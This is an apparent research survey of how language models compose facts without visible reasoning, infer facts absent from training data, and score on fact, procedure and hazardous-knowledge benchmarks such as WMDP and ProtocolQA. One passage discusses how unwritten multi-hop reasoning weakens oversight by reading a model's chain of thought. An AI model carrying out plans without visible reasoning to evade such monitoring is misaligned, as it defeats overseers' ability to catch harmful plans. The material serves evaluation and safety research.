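Filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question, somewhat raised the scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its scores are also slightly less certain than the others because users can't switch off its thinking. It was instructed to answer immediately, and any reply with visible reasoning was counted as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unnoticed. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

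Gaps in knowledge don't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, so if knowledge were the only limit, it should have answered over 99% of the two-hop questions correctly. Yet when it had to answer immediately, it did worse on them than Opus 4.

Combining facts is harder when one lookup depends on the result of another. Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time when asked to add two unrelated numbers that a model can look up in parallel, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. Similar questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a lookup that can't start until the sum is known. On these, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell to 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89% to 36%.

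*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test of open models. It uses chains of up to six Wikidata facts and includes a chain only if the model answered each fact in it correctly on its own. With thinking off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined the facts in 37 to 64% of the two-hop chains and at most 12% of the four-hop ones. If each extra hop reduced accuracy by the same proportion, the best two-hop model would still get 26% (0.64³) of the four-hop chains right.

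The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains as decoys. All three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly. Kimi answered 81% correctly at four hops and 29% at six. Much smaller or less trained models can't reliably answer even two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models of up to eight billion parameters did little or no better than guessing on a two-hop question about birth years, although seven short sentences in the prompt contained all the facts they needed.

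OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to go further than any of these models. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts by hand and gave them to Astra and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no thinking allowed. Four of the prompts use the same chain at different lengths. The shortest goes from the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, to the number of letters in his surname, to the element with that atomic number. The longer ones replace "Belgrade" with a description that the model has to work out first.

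| Where the chain starts | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river through Ulm" for the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The step counts include counting letters, which isn't a fact lookup. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three, but adds that the hop labels may be off by one.

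This is a small and unsystematic test. Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question, not how well it handles chains of that length. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. Nobody searched the training text for shortcuts, though Subramani had just made up many of the questions. The gap between the two models is harder to dismiss, because Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports this. Across its 37 benchmarks, Astra did much better than earlier models at answering immediately on tasks that need steps in sequence, including chained lookups.

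### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and in most designs each layer runs once for each token. To answer the question about "Imagine" immediately, the model has to find Lennon in the lower layers and then his wife in the remaining layers.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how combining facts fails in a small eight-layer model trained from scratch on 40,000 facts about invented entities. The training data stated every fact on its own. It could also include two-hop questions, which drew on 95% of the facts and never on the other 5%.

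The model eventually answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had been available for other two-hop questions in training. If it had learned the second fact only in isolation, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained. If only the first fact had been learned in isolation, the model still improved, but later.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers. When the model learns a single fact, such as that Lennon's wife is Yoko Ono, the lower layers look up "Yoko Ono" from "Lennon", and the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output word. In the two-hop question, the lower layers first have to find Lennon, so the upper layers have to look up his wife, which they never learned to do for this fact. Measurements inside the model fit this account. A linear formula predicted the final state from the state at the fifth layer almost perfectly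 for single facts but much less accurately for two-hop questions, so the layers after the fifth were doing more than a simple conversion on those questions.

The account also helps explain an odd result from Balesni and colleagues. They had wondered whether their models failed because the second fact was stored in an earlier layer than the first. But if facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50% rather than at chance. When they forced the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, the model still failed. They suspect that a model represents Lennon differently as an answer than as the start of a lookup, so the higher layers may be unable to use the first answer to look up the second fact.

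If that is the problem, a model should do better when it can send its intermediate result back through the layers that look up facts. Zhang and colleagues built such a looped model, which runs the same four layers twice. On questions that combine two facts the model had learned only in isolation, accuracy rose from near chance to between 54% and 84%, depending on the design and the data.

Looping doesn't always work, though. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used a harder test in which the linking entity never appears in a two-hop training example. A standard model and two looped ones answered almost none of these questions. A new design that passes the linking entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word answered almost all of them, but only when training rewarded the final answer alone. When the model was trained to predict every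 token, as real language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell. During the decline, it still recalled both facts but failed at the second hop.

Subramani suspects that Astra's results come from looping, which press reports say it uses. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, cautions that reporters may have misunderstood the method, and that making a model larger could also let it do more before it writes anything. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on small models show that looping can help, but they can't establish what happens inside Astra.

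Training data matters as much as model design. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models got 97% of single facts right but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Their single-fact accuracy would predict a two-hop score of about 94%.

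Karmim and colleagues then added text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine different formats. For those people, accuracy on two-hop questions rose to as much as 76%. For everyone else it stayed at 1 or 2% in every format, so the models had learned something about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts. The texts that helped left out the link between the facts, as the test questions do, while texts that spelled it out didn't help on their own.

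With enough examples, a small model can learn a more general method, but the number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of hops. In an artificial world of 500 entities and 20 relations, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, needed about 20,000 example questions to teach a model to answer two-hop questions directly. Three hops took ten times as many examples, and four hops a hundred times as many. The number of possible chains of relations from each entity grows from 20² = 400 for two hops to 20³ = 8,000 for three and 20⁴ = 160,000 for four. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the original 20,000 examples were enough for four hops, so the extra examples were needed more because of the variety of combinations than the length of the chain.

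Single-fact scores are therefore a poor guide to what a model can combine at once. Two models can recall the same facts but differ completely in combining them, because one was trained on text that combines them or has layers that can reuse an intermediate result.

### Answering at once and answering with thinking

Thinking removes most of the problem. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text and only a single lookup remains. GPT-4o scored 92.8% on Yang and colleagues' questions when it could reason first, compared with 7.6% when it had to answer immediately. The kind of link also made much less difference when it could reason. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 96.8% of the questions about ages, elements and prizes, a set that includes four-hop questions.

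The 81% estimate is therefore fairly close for a model that thinks before answering. If GPT-4o could recall both facts for 81% of a set of questions and combined them correctly for 92.8% of those, it would get about 75% of the set right. Without thinking first, it would get about 6% right. The true figure with thinking could be higher, since thinking also helps models recall single facts.

Results with thinking are therefore a better measure of what users can get out of a model, because users can nearly always let it reason. A model that scores low when it answers without reasoning first may still be able to combine facts it knows into an answer.

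The scores for immediate answers also bear on the claim that people can supervise a model by reading its reasoning. If a model has to write down its intermediate steps, a reader can catch a harmful plan. Astra's results weaken that argument because it can do several steps without writing them down. But chains of trivia are an imperfect stand-in for harmful planning. Balesni and colleagues point out that the facts an AI agent needs may already be in its prompt, where models combine them much more easily, and recommend testing directly whether agents can carry out harmful tasks without visible reasoning.

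Testing facts in combination also helps show whether a change to one fact reaches the facts that depend on it. Detkov and colleagues give the example of a model updated with the name of a new president. It may repeat the name correctly but fail to answer who the president's spouse is, even though it answers correctly when asked about that person by name. Testing only the edited fact would miss this failure. For the same reason, researchers use multi-hop questions to test whether unlearning has worked.

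### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that its training data never states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance from "City 50337" to known cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. No statement named the city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away from it, but the model learned that it was Paris. One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third determines which is correct.

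Treutlein and colleagues did this for five cities and trained ten copies of the model. When asked which city the number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time, even though they had to answer immediately and the prompt contained none of the distances. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The food question takes a second hop, and their success on it fits the mixed experiment by Balesni and colleagues, because the identity of City 50337 was new but the models had known about French food since their original training.

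The models probably worked out the city during training, not when they read the question. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the distance statements into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked for an immediate answer, it essentially failed.

They found the same ability in other tasks, with uneven results:

- After training on single coin flips, models gave a higher probability to a bias of 0.8 if their coin really had that bias than if its bias was 0.7. This identified the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have pooled many examples.
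- After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, models could often write out the function behind them, such as x + 14, and run it backwards. They struggled with more complicated functions and were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one learned function to the result of another.
- When each example came from one of two unnamed functions, models identified the pair better than the baseline but still did poorly.

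Later experiments extended this from facts about the world to facts about the model itself. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could say that the code it writes is insecure. Another model, trained to give 19th-century names for birds, began to behave in general as if it were in the 19th century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts a similar case in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risky. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models also absorb more from a source whose statements fit the rest of their training data than from one whose statements conflict with it.

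A fact probe on City 50337 would rightly count "Paris" as knowledge. But the correct answer doesn't show that any training document stated the fact, and in this case none did. The worry behind *Connecting the Dots* was that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact but leave enough hints for the model to infer it.

Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to work out anything dangerous this way, because that would take much more complex inference. Their task was also easier than it would be in practice. Each model trained on about 5,000 statements per city, all with the same label, whereas hints in ordinary text are scattered among irrelevant material. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both, so the GPT-3.5 figures probably understate what current models can infer.

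## Do fact scores track knowledge of procedures and conditions?

A triple leaves out order and conditions, but a model's fact score could still indicate how well it knows both. If the models that know the most facts are also the best at carrying out tasks, testers could run the easier fact test and use it to predict task performance. To check this, researchers have to test the same models on both facts and tasks in the same subject. Few have done so, and the main studies use multiple-choice or open questions instead of cloze prompts built from triples.

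### One test of facts, concepts and procedures

*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 345 knowledge points, each a single topic, from three public study guides for computer security. Two practitioners sorted them into three types, and a more experienced colleague settled disagreements. Factual topics, such as common file formats, require only memorization, conceptual topics, such as the internet protocol TCP, require an understanding of principles, and procedural topics, such as the programming language Python, require practice.

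GPT-4 Turbo wrote multiple-choice questions from a text about each topic, and people spent 772 hours checking and correcting them, which left 11,050 questions. A model got credit for a question only if it chose the right option in all five runs with that option in each of the four positions.

On 276 of the 345 topics, at least one of the 12 models got 90% or more of the questions right. Of these 276 topics, 230 (83%) were factual or conceptual, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the models are strong in those areas. But 257 of all 345 topics (74%) are factual or conceptual, so the success rate within each type is more informative than the 83%.

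| Type | Topics | Best model at 90% or more | Best model at 80 to 90% | Best model below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 121 | 106 (88%) | 11 | 4 |
| Conceptual | 136 | 124 (91%) | 11 | 1 |
| Procedural | 88 | 46 (52%) | 18 | 24 |

Even these rates make models look better on the factual topics, because those topics have about five questions each, while the procedural ones have about 91. With five questions, a model has to get them all right to reach 90%. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would do that by chance 44% of the time, but it would reach 90% on a set of 91 questions only about 11% of the time. Measuring accuracy over all the questions of each type avoids this problem.

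| Model | Factual | Conceptual | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.2% | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.4% | 93.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.1% | 88.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.0% | 78.5% | 43.1% |

All 12 models scored 13 to 37 percentage points lower on procedures than on facts. The order of the models was nearly the same on both, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two scores. Factual scores can therefore be used to predict which models are better at procedures, but they are much too high to use as estimates of how good those models are.

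Some of the gap may come from how Wang and colleagues made the questions. They took the factual ones from short descriptions, about 700 tokens per topic, and the procedural ones from manuals and tutorials, about 70,000 tokens per topic. A question from deep inside a manual is probably harder than one from a summary. But the models did as well on the conceptual questions as on the factual ones, even though the conceptual questions came from texts about 20 times as long, so length can't be the whole explanation.

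Rarity also affects how well the models do. They did well on everyday commands and on installing software, and many of their weak topics were specialized tools that seldom appear in training text. But they were also weak on SQL, the standard language for querying databases, which is common.

### Repeats with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with 2026 models. The closest parallel is *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026), which tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on practice questions for professional certificates. Two of its question sets cover exams from Fortinet, a maker of network security equipment. Many of the top models reached the usual pass mark of about 80% on the set about general concepts in protecting industrial systems, but the best score on the set about setting up and managing Fortinet's own products was 62.4%.

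That looks like the same gap between concepts and procedures. But the models also did badly on a set about an industrial security standard, even though that set tests terms and definitions more than operations. Only one model passed, with 81%. The models may be weak on anything that few public documents describe, whether it is a fact or a procedure.

*InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tested 2026 models on the published methods of well-known investors. Some questions ask for facts about a method, and others ask the model to reconstruct the method's decisions in order. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and two cheaper Gemini models all scored 1.6 to 4.0 points higher on reconstruction than on the hardest factual questions. An early pilot had shown a 16-point drop on reconstruction, which Chen and Qu now attribute to the pilot itself.

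The result depends on the scoring, though. Claude's overall score for reconstruction was 93%, but when Chen and Qu marked each decision in the sequence separately, the frontier models got only about 77%. They conclude that the overall score rewards fluent prose and hides missing steps. They call these results preliminary, partly because they did not use the same judge throughout. Factual questions have no sequence to mark, so there is no equivalent factual score to compare with the 77%.

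### Recognizing, ordering and writing steps

Procedural knowledge involves more than one ability. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 6,885 everyday procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, each in several ways. For the last row of the table, a small language model checked each plan for errors serious enough to prevent success.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Command A | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
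| Choose the missing step from four options | 73.6% | 59.1% | 24.9% |
| Find a step that belongs to another procedure | 66.5% | 61.2% | 56.9% |
| Put shuffled steps in order | 63.0% | 44.3% | 45.3% |
| Write a whole plan without a serious error | 92.1% | 67.4% | 66.2% |

The first task, the fill-in task, is the most similar to a cloze prompt. Qwen3 14B did no better than guessing on it, yet two thirds of the plans it wrote were acceptable, about the same share as for Command A. A tester who used only the fill-in task would have concluded that Qwen3 14B knew almost nothing about these procedures.

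GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order for 86.8% of two-step procedures and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. A random order of nine steps would be right once in 362,880 tries, so even 33.1% reflects a good deal of knowledge. Some of the orders marked wrong would also work, because a cook can often chop the onions before or after measuring the rice. The reference procedures are also imperfect; in a sample of 200, a majority of the human reviewers accepted 81.5% as correct.

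In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) distinguish describing a procedure from carrying it out, and point out that a model can't replace a kitchen tap. A plan for changing a wheel may be faultless without showing what the model would do when a nut sticks. The judges that mark such plans can only read them, and they can be wrong. The small judge in *StepBench* agreed with the majority of human reviewers 82.5% of the time. The difference between describing and doing is much smaller in arithmetic and programming, because a model that writes out a calculation has carried it out, and a tester can run a program to see if it works.

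### The training text behind facts and procedures

A model may also learn facts and procedures from different documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that most influenced two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 that required a simple mathematical procedure, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

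The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the answers change. Doing that for millions of documents would cost far too much, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with an influence function:

I(x) = -∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is a training document and θ is the model's weights. The function f measures, on a log scale, the probability the model assigns to its answer, and L measures the model's error in predicting the document. H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. Each gradient (∇) gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise f or L fastest. The score is positive if learning to predict the document better also makes the answer more probable. Ruis and colleagues computed this score for each of 5 million documents on every question, then compared the rankings.

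The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Some of the missing answers were in the sample, since for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions it contained results of single steps in documents that had little influence.

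The method mattered for the mathematical questions. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, whatever the numbers were, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such link. Questions that looked similar to the mathematical ones but needed no calculation mostly didn't show the link either, so similar wording doesn't explain it. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that gave the method as a formula or a program.

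These results suggest that a model learns a fact from documents that state it, and learns a procedure from many documents that apply it to different cases. They don't show that facts and procedures occupy different parts of the weights. The estimate covered only one type of layer and held the rest of the model fixed.

The sample was also a small part of the training text, so it may have missed rare documents that contain the worked answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant, and subtracting and multiplying small numbers is common. However, one result complicates the simple picture: in the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may have to appear many times in training before a model memorizes it, but they allow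 that the result could be noise. Slopes and sums are also a narrow sample of procedures, so the results for cooking or bicycle repair might differ.

### Factual and procedural hints

Another approach is to give a model each kind of knowledge separately and see which helps more. In a pilot study reported in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write two short hints for each problem in three difficult tests. The factual hint gave definitions, formulas or theorems, and the procedural hint gave a general plan and ways to check the work. Neither was allowed to reveal the answer. Six models then tried the problems with each hint and with none. The table shows the average gain over no hint, in percentage points.

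| Test | Factual hint | Procedural hint |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 14.1 | 15.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Average | 7.8 | 9.4 |

The procedural hints gave every model a larger average gain than the factual hints did. But the overall difference is only 1.6 points, and the factual hints did better in 4 of the 18 combinations of model and test. About two thirds of the difference on AIME comes from one model, which gained 16.7 points from procedural hints and 9.6 from factual ones. That gap is about two problems, since AIME 2024 has 30.

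Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 unequal instructions for writing the hints. They asked it to write the procedural hint as help with the problem, but told it not to explain in the factual hint how the facts related to the problem. This put the factual hint at a disadvantage. The pilot therefore shows that models can use both kinds of help, but gives only weak evidence that they need procedural help more.

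The gains are also hard to compare between models, because a strong model has fewer mistakes left to correct. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (2024) adjusts for this by scoring a procedural hint as (e₀ - eₚ)/e₀, where e₀ is the error rate without a hint and eₚ is the error rate with it. A hint that cuts errors from 40% to 30% scores 0.25, and so does one that cuts them from 8% to 6%, although the raw gains are 10 and 2 percentage points. The same formula gives a score for factual hints and for both kinds together.

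### Rules, exceptions and dates

Most tests of conditional knowledge supply the condition and check whether the model's answer accounts for it, as Anuyah and colleagues did with medical claims. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) invented the rules so that models couldn't rely on memory. One rule is that anyone who is happy goes to the forest, and another is that anyone who enters a forest catches fire. A model that applies both should conclude that a happy person will catch fire. Some questions require one rule, some require up to eight separate rules, and some require a chain of up to four steps.

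The model first has to find the relevant rules in a shared collection, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 both had trouble when the collection was large. Yu and colleagues built a system that searches the rules again at each step of its reasoning. With 10,000 rules, it ranked a correct one first more than 85% of the time, over 60 points better than the strongest alternative. It also raised average accuracy on the questions by up to 19 points. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in noticing which rule applies, as it does for Ryle's weak chess player, who can recite the maxims.

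*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on a condition when no question reminds them of it. In one kind of task, a certain type of file causes failures over four exchanges, the conversation turns to something else for two, and then the same type of file comes up again. The model passes only if its first action takes the earlier failures into account. Other tasks teach the model a new routine, such as giving a command's inputs in reverse order, and require it to use the routine after 10 to 15 distracting exchanges.

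None of the 17 models scored above 66% overall, and five doctoral students did far better. The models succeeded 75.0% of the time when they had to learn a preference, but only 17.6% when they had to learn not to do something. The best model at learning routines did much worse at learning from failures, so skill at one did not reliably predict skill at the other. Giving agents a memory to store and look up past exchanges did not consistently improve their results. This suggests that having the information available wasn't enough, although the test covers lessons from a conversation, not knowledge from training.

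Chen and Qu's investment questions come closer to testing whether a model has stored conditions. Warren Buffett first considers whether he understands a business, and he has said that he doesn't understand drug companies. A model that applies his method to a drug company should therefore reject it at once. If it goes on to discuss the share price, it may know all his criteria but have missed the condition for stopping. Frontier models scored 57 to 62% under the decision-by-decision marking when they had to apply such methods to new cases.

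The date can also be a condition on whether a triple is correct. Buffett rejected airlines as a business, bought $7.7 billion of airline shares in 2016 and sold them at a loss in 2020, so a triple that records his opinion of airlines is right only for some years. Chen and Qu ask how his position changed, and a model that gives only the early opinion scores zero on that question.

Models also leave preconditions out of written plans. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the owner of a share in an apartment must notify the co-owners and then wait 30 days for them to make an offer before selling to anyone else. A model's plan included the notary, the letter and the postal receipt, but left out the wait. The same model might well have answered "30 days" if asked directly how long the co-owners have. Chang and colleagues did not ask this, so we can't compare the model's answer with its plan.

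There are very few direct comparisons of this kind. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues paired their tests with fact probes on the same conditions. Elshabrawy and colleagues generated questions that would suit such a comparison, but did not test how well models answer them. The case that fact scores miss conditional knowledge therefore rests mostly on the form of the questions and on models' failures to use conditions, with little evidence from matched scores.

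### Why the scores can rise together and still come apart

The correlation of 0.99 in Wang and colleagues' data is the best evidence that fact scores track procedures. Rahmani and colleagues found a similar pattern among tests of procedures. Across 14 model configurations, the quality of whole plans correlated with performance on each of the five simpler tasks at 0.85 to 0.96. The correlation was lowest for choosing a missing step.

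These figures compare different models. Wang and colleagues' models range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, and larger models with better training do better at nearly everything. Scores for facts and procedures could therefore rise together even if neither kind of knowledge depends on the other, just as height and reading ability rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age. To test whether one depends on the other, researchers have to change one and measure the other.

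Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three models on how-to procedures. The models' scores on new procedures rose by more than 10 points, with no systematic losses on 12 standard tests. Targeted training can therefore greatly improve performance on procedures, but without a matched fact probe, we can't tell whether the models' factual knowledge of the same subjects changed.

The gap between related versions of a model can also vary from task to task. Command A Reasoning wrote acceptable plans 82.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the ordinary Command A, but was 15 points less accurate at choosing a missing step. In Wang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with extra training in reasoning, scored 2.6 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 on facts and 5.2 points lower on procedures. Neither pair is a controlled comparison, because the two Command A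 models may differ in more than reasoning, and Wang and colleagues tried only one style of prompt on DeepSeek-R1 but used the best result of three for the other models.

A higher fact score is a reasonable sign of better procedural knowledge when someone is comparing two ordinary models. It is a much weaker sign when a developer has deliberately changed what a model knows, because the correlation comes from models without such changes. If models learn procedures from different documents than facts, as Ruis and colleagues' results suggest, a developer could remove the documents that state a set of facts from the training data, and the model could still learn most of the related procedures.

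## What tests of dangerous capability ask, and what fact questions leave out

People who test a model for dangerous capability want to know whether it would materially help someone do serious harm, beyond what they could do with a search engine and textbooks. This help is usually called uplift, and one measure of it is the ratio p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the share of people who succeed at a task with the model and p₀ is the share who succeed without it. A model can know many dangerous facts and still give little uplift, because the facts may be easy to find elsewhere, or people may be failing for reasons other than not knowing them.

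Those other reasons matter a great deal in a long practical project. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a beginner gets each one right 90% of the time. The whole project then succeeds in only 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). If an adviser helps the beginner troubleshoot and fix half of the failures, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole project succeeds 36% of the time, about three times as often. The beginner also needs judgement, for example to decide whether a poor result calls for another try or a different method. An assessor therefore has to ask about procedural and conditional knowledge as well as facts.

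### WMDP and why it is a proxy

WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge mentioned earlier, is short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built it with a large group of academics and technical consultants from the Center for AI Safety, the University of California, Berkeley, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the company Scale AI and other organizations, at a cost of more than $200,000. An early draft had 4,157 questions. The published version has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

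The writers began with threat models, which are accounts of the stages an attacker would go through, and wrote questions about knowledge useful at those stages. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

A public test of the most dangerous facts would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore chose knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it, which is why the test's name includes the word "proxy". Experts removed questions they considered too sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export rules. The test relies on the assumption that a model without this neighbouring knowledge will also lack the dangerous knowledge.

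To check this assumption, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. The public questions are therefore a reasonable stand-in for more sensitive questions of the same kind. But the withheld questions were also multiple choice, so the check doesn't measure whether a model that answers them could help anyone carry out a project. Li and colleagues claim only that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, and that a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine what it knows in the right sequence of steps.

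### Right answers without the question

A model can do well on WMDP without knowing much biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part, where random guessing scores 25%. Perhaps the question writers added details to the right answers to make them strictly correct.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave three language models the four options without the question, and the models chose the right option 50 to 55% of the time. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly has no training data from after December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If their successes had been independent, the figure would have been about 14% (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501), so the models were probably using the same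 features of the options.

The first repaired test leaves out these 405 questions and keeps the other 868. A model with 6.9 billion parameters that O'Brien and colleagues trained on ordinary text got 73% of the removed questions right but only 43% of the remaining ones. Some of the removed questions may have been fair tests, though. If three options are false statements about viruses and the fourth is true, a model that knows biology can find the true one without the question. The repair is also incomplete, because the published figures imply that Llama 3.3 70B still chose the right option for about a third of the 868 questions without seeing the question text.

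In the second repaired test, O'Brien and colleagues put only the question in the prompt and score each of the four answers separately, so the options never appear together. This is much like BEAR's scoring of whole sentences, but with a correction for length. They call it a cloze test, although the prompt has no blank. They removed 197 questions that depend on seeing all the options, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers, leaving 1,076.

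The cloze version is harder to game because most tricks depend on comparing the options. When a model sees all the options together, it can use differences in length or wording, or contradictions between them. It can't do that when it scores each answer separately. In the researchers' data-filtering experiment, models trained without most of the relevant biology scored no better than chance on the cloze version, but about 34% on the 868 multiple-choice questions. The cloze version still has shortcuts, since a smoothly worded wrong answer can score higher than a clumsy right one, but it is the better measure of a model's knowledge.

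### Where the tested knowledge comes from

WMDP comes with a "forget corpus", a collection of documents that researchers can use to make a model forget hazardous material. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked whether any longer word from each correct answer appears in this corpus. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They then read five of the cybersecurity matches, and only one document contained information close to the answer. Another of the five questions was about the output of a short program, and its only link to the corpus was the word "checksum".

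Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus covers only 10 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. This estimate is rough, because one genuine match in five would give about 9%, and five questions are too few to establish a rate. The researchers also had a reason to look for a mismatch, since their unlearning method had lowered the cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points. Still, a document can't supply the output of a program it doesn't contain. Part of the cybersecurity score reflects general skill with computers, so it is hard to attribute a drop in the score to the loss of particular facts.

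### Tests closer to practice

ProtocolQA, part of a set of biology tests called LAB-Bench, has 82 multiple-choice questions about protocols, which are written instructions for experiments. Each question uses a published protocol with a step changed or left out, describes the bad result, and asks the model to choose the correction. A similar question about baking would give a bread recipe without the yeast, say that the loaf came out flat, and ask what to change. The model has to reason from a bad result back to its cause, which a beginner would need help doing. This is still easier than real troubleshooting, because someone has already described the problem clearly and listed the possible fixes.

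Developers run such tests alongside fact tests before they release a model. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter programming model whose weights anyone can download. The model scored about 53% on ProtocolQA, below human experts. The test had only 82 questions, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

Meta also gave the model and three other open models a harder protocol test, BioLP-Bench, which is not multiple choice. The model has to find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and ignore harmless changes to the protocol. For cybersecurity, Meta used Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and part of WMDP. It counted a Cybench problem as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts.

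| Model | WMDP, biology | BioLP-Bench | WMDP, cybersecurity | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 15.9% | 70.5% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 25.0% | 61.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 25.0% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 17.7% | 63.6% | 25.0% |

The large drop from the first column to the second is hard to interpret because guessing earns 25% on WMDP and almost nothing on BioLP-Bench. Two private tests that Meta developed with outside experts allow a fairer comparison, because both are multiple choice with one right answer. Both tests cover harmless organisms chosen for their similarity to dangerous ones. The four models scored 70 to 77% on laboratory knowledge, including some troubleshooting, and 44 to 51% on putting protocol steps in order and finding missing ones. Each model scored 20 to 26 points lower on the second test.

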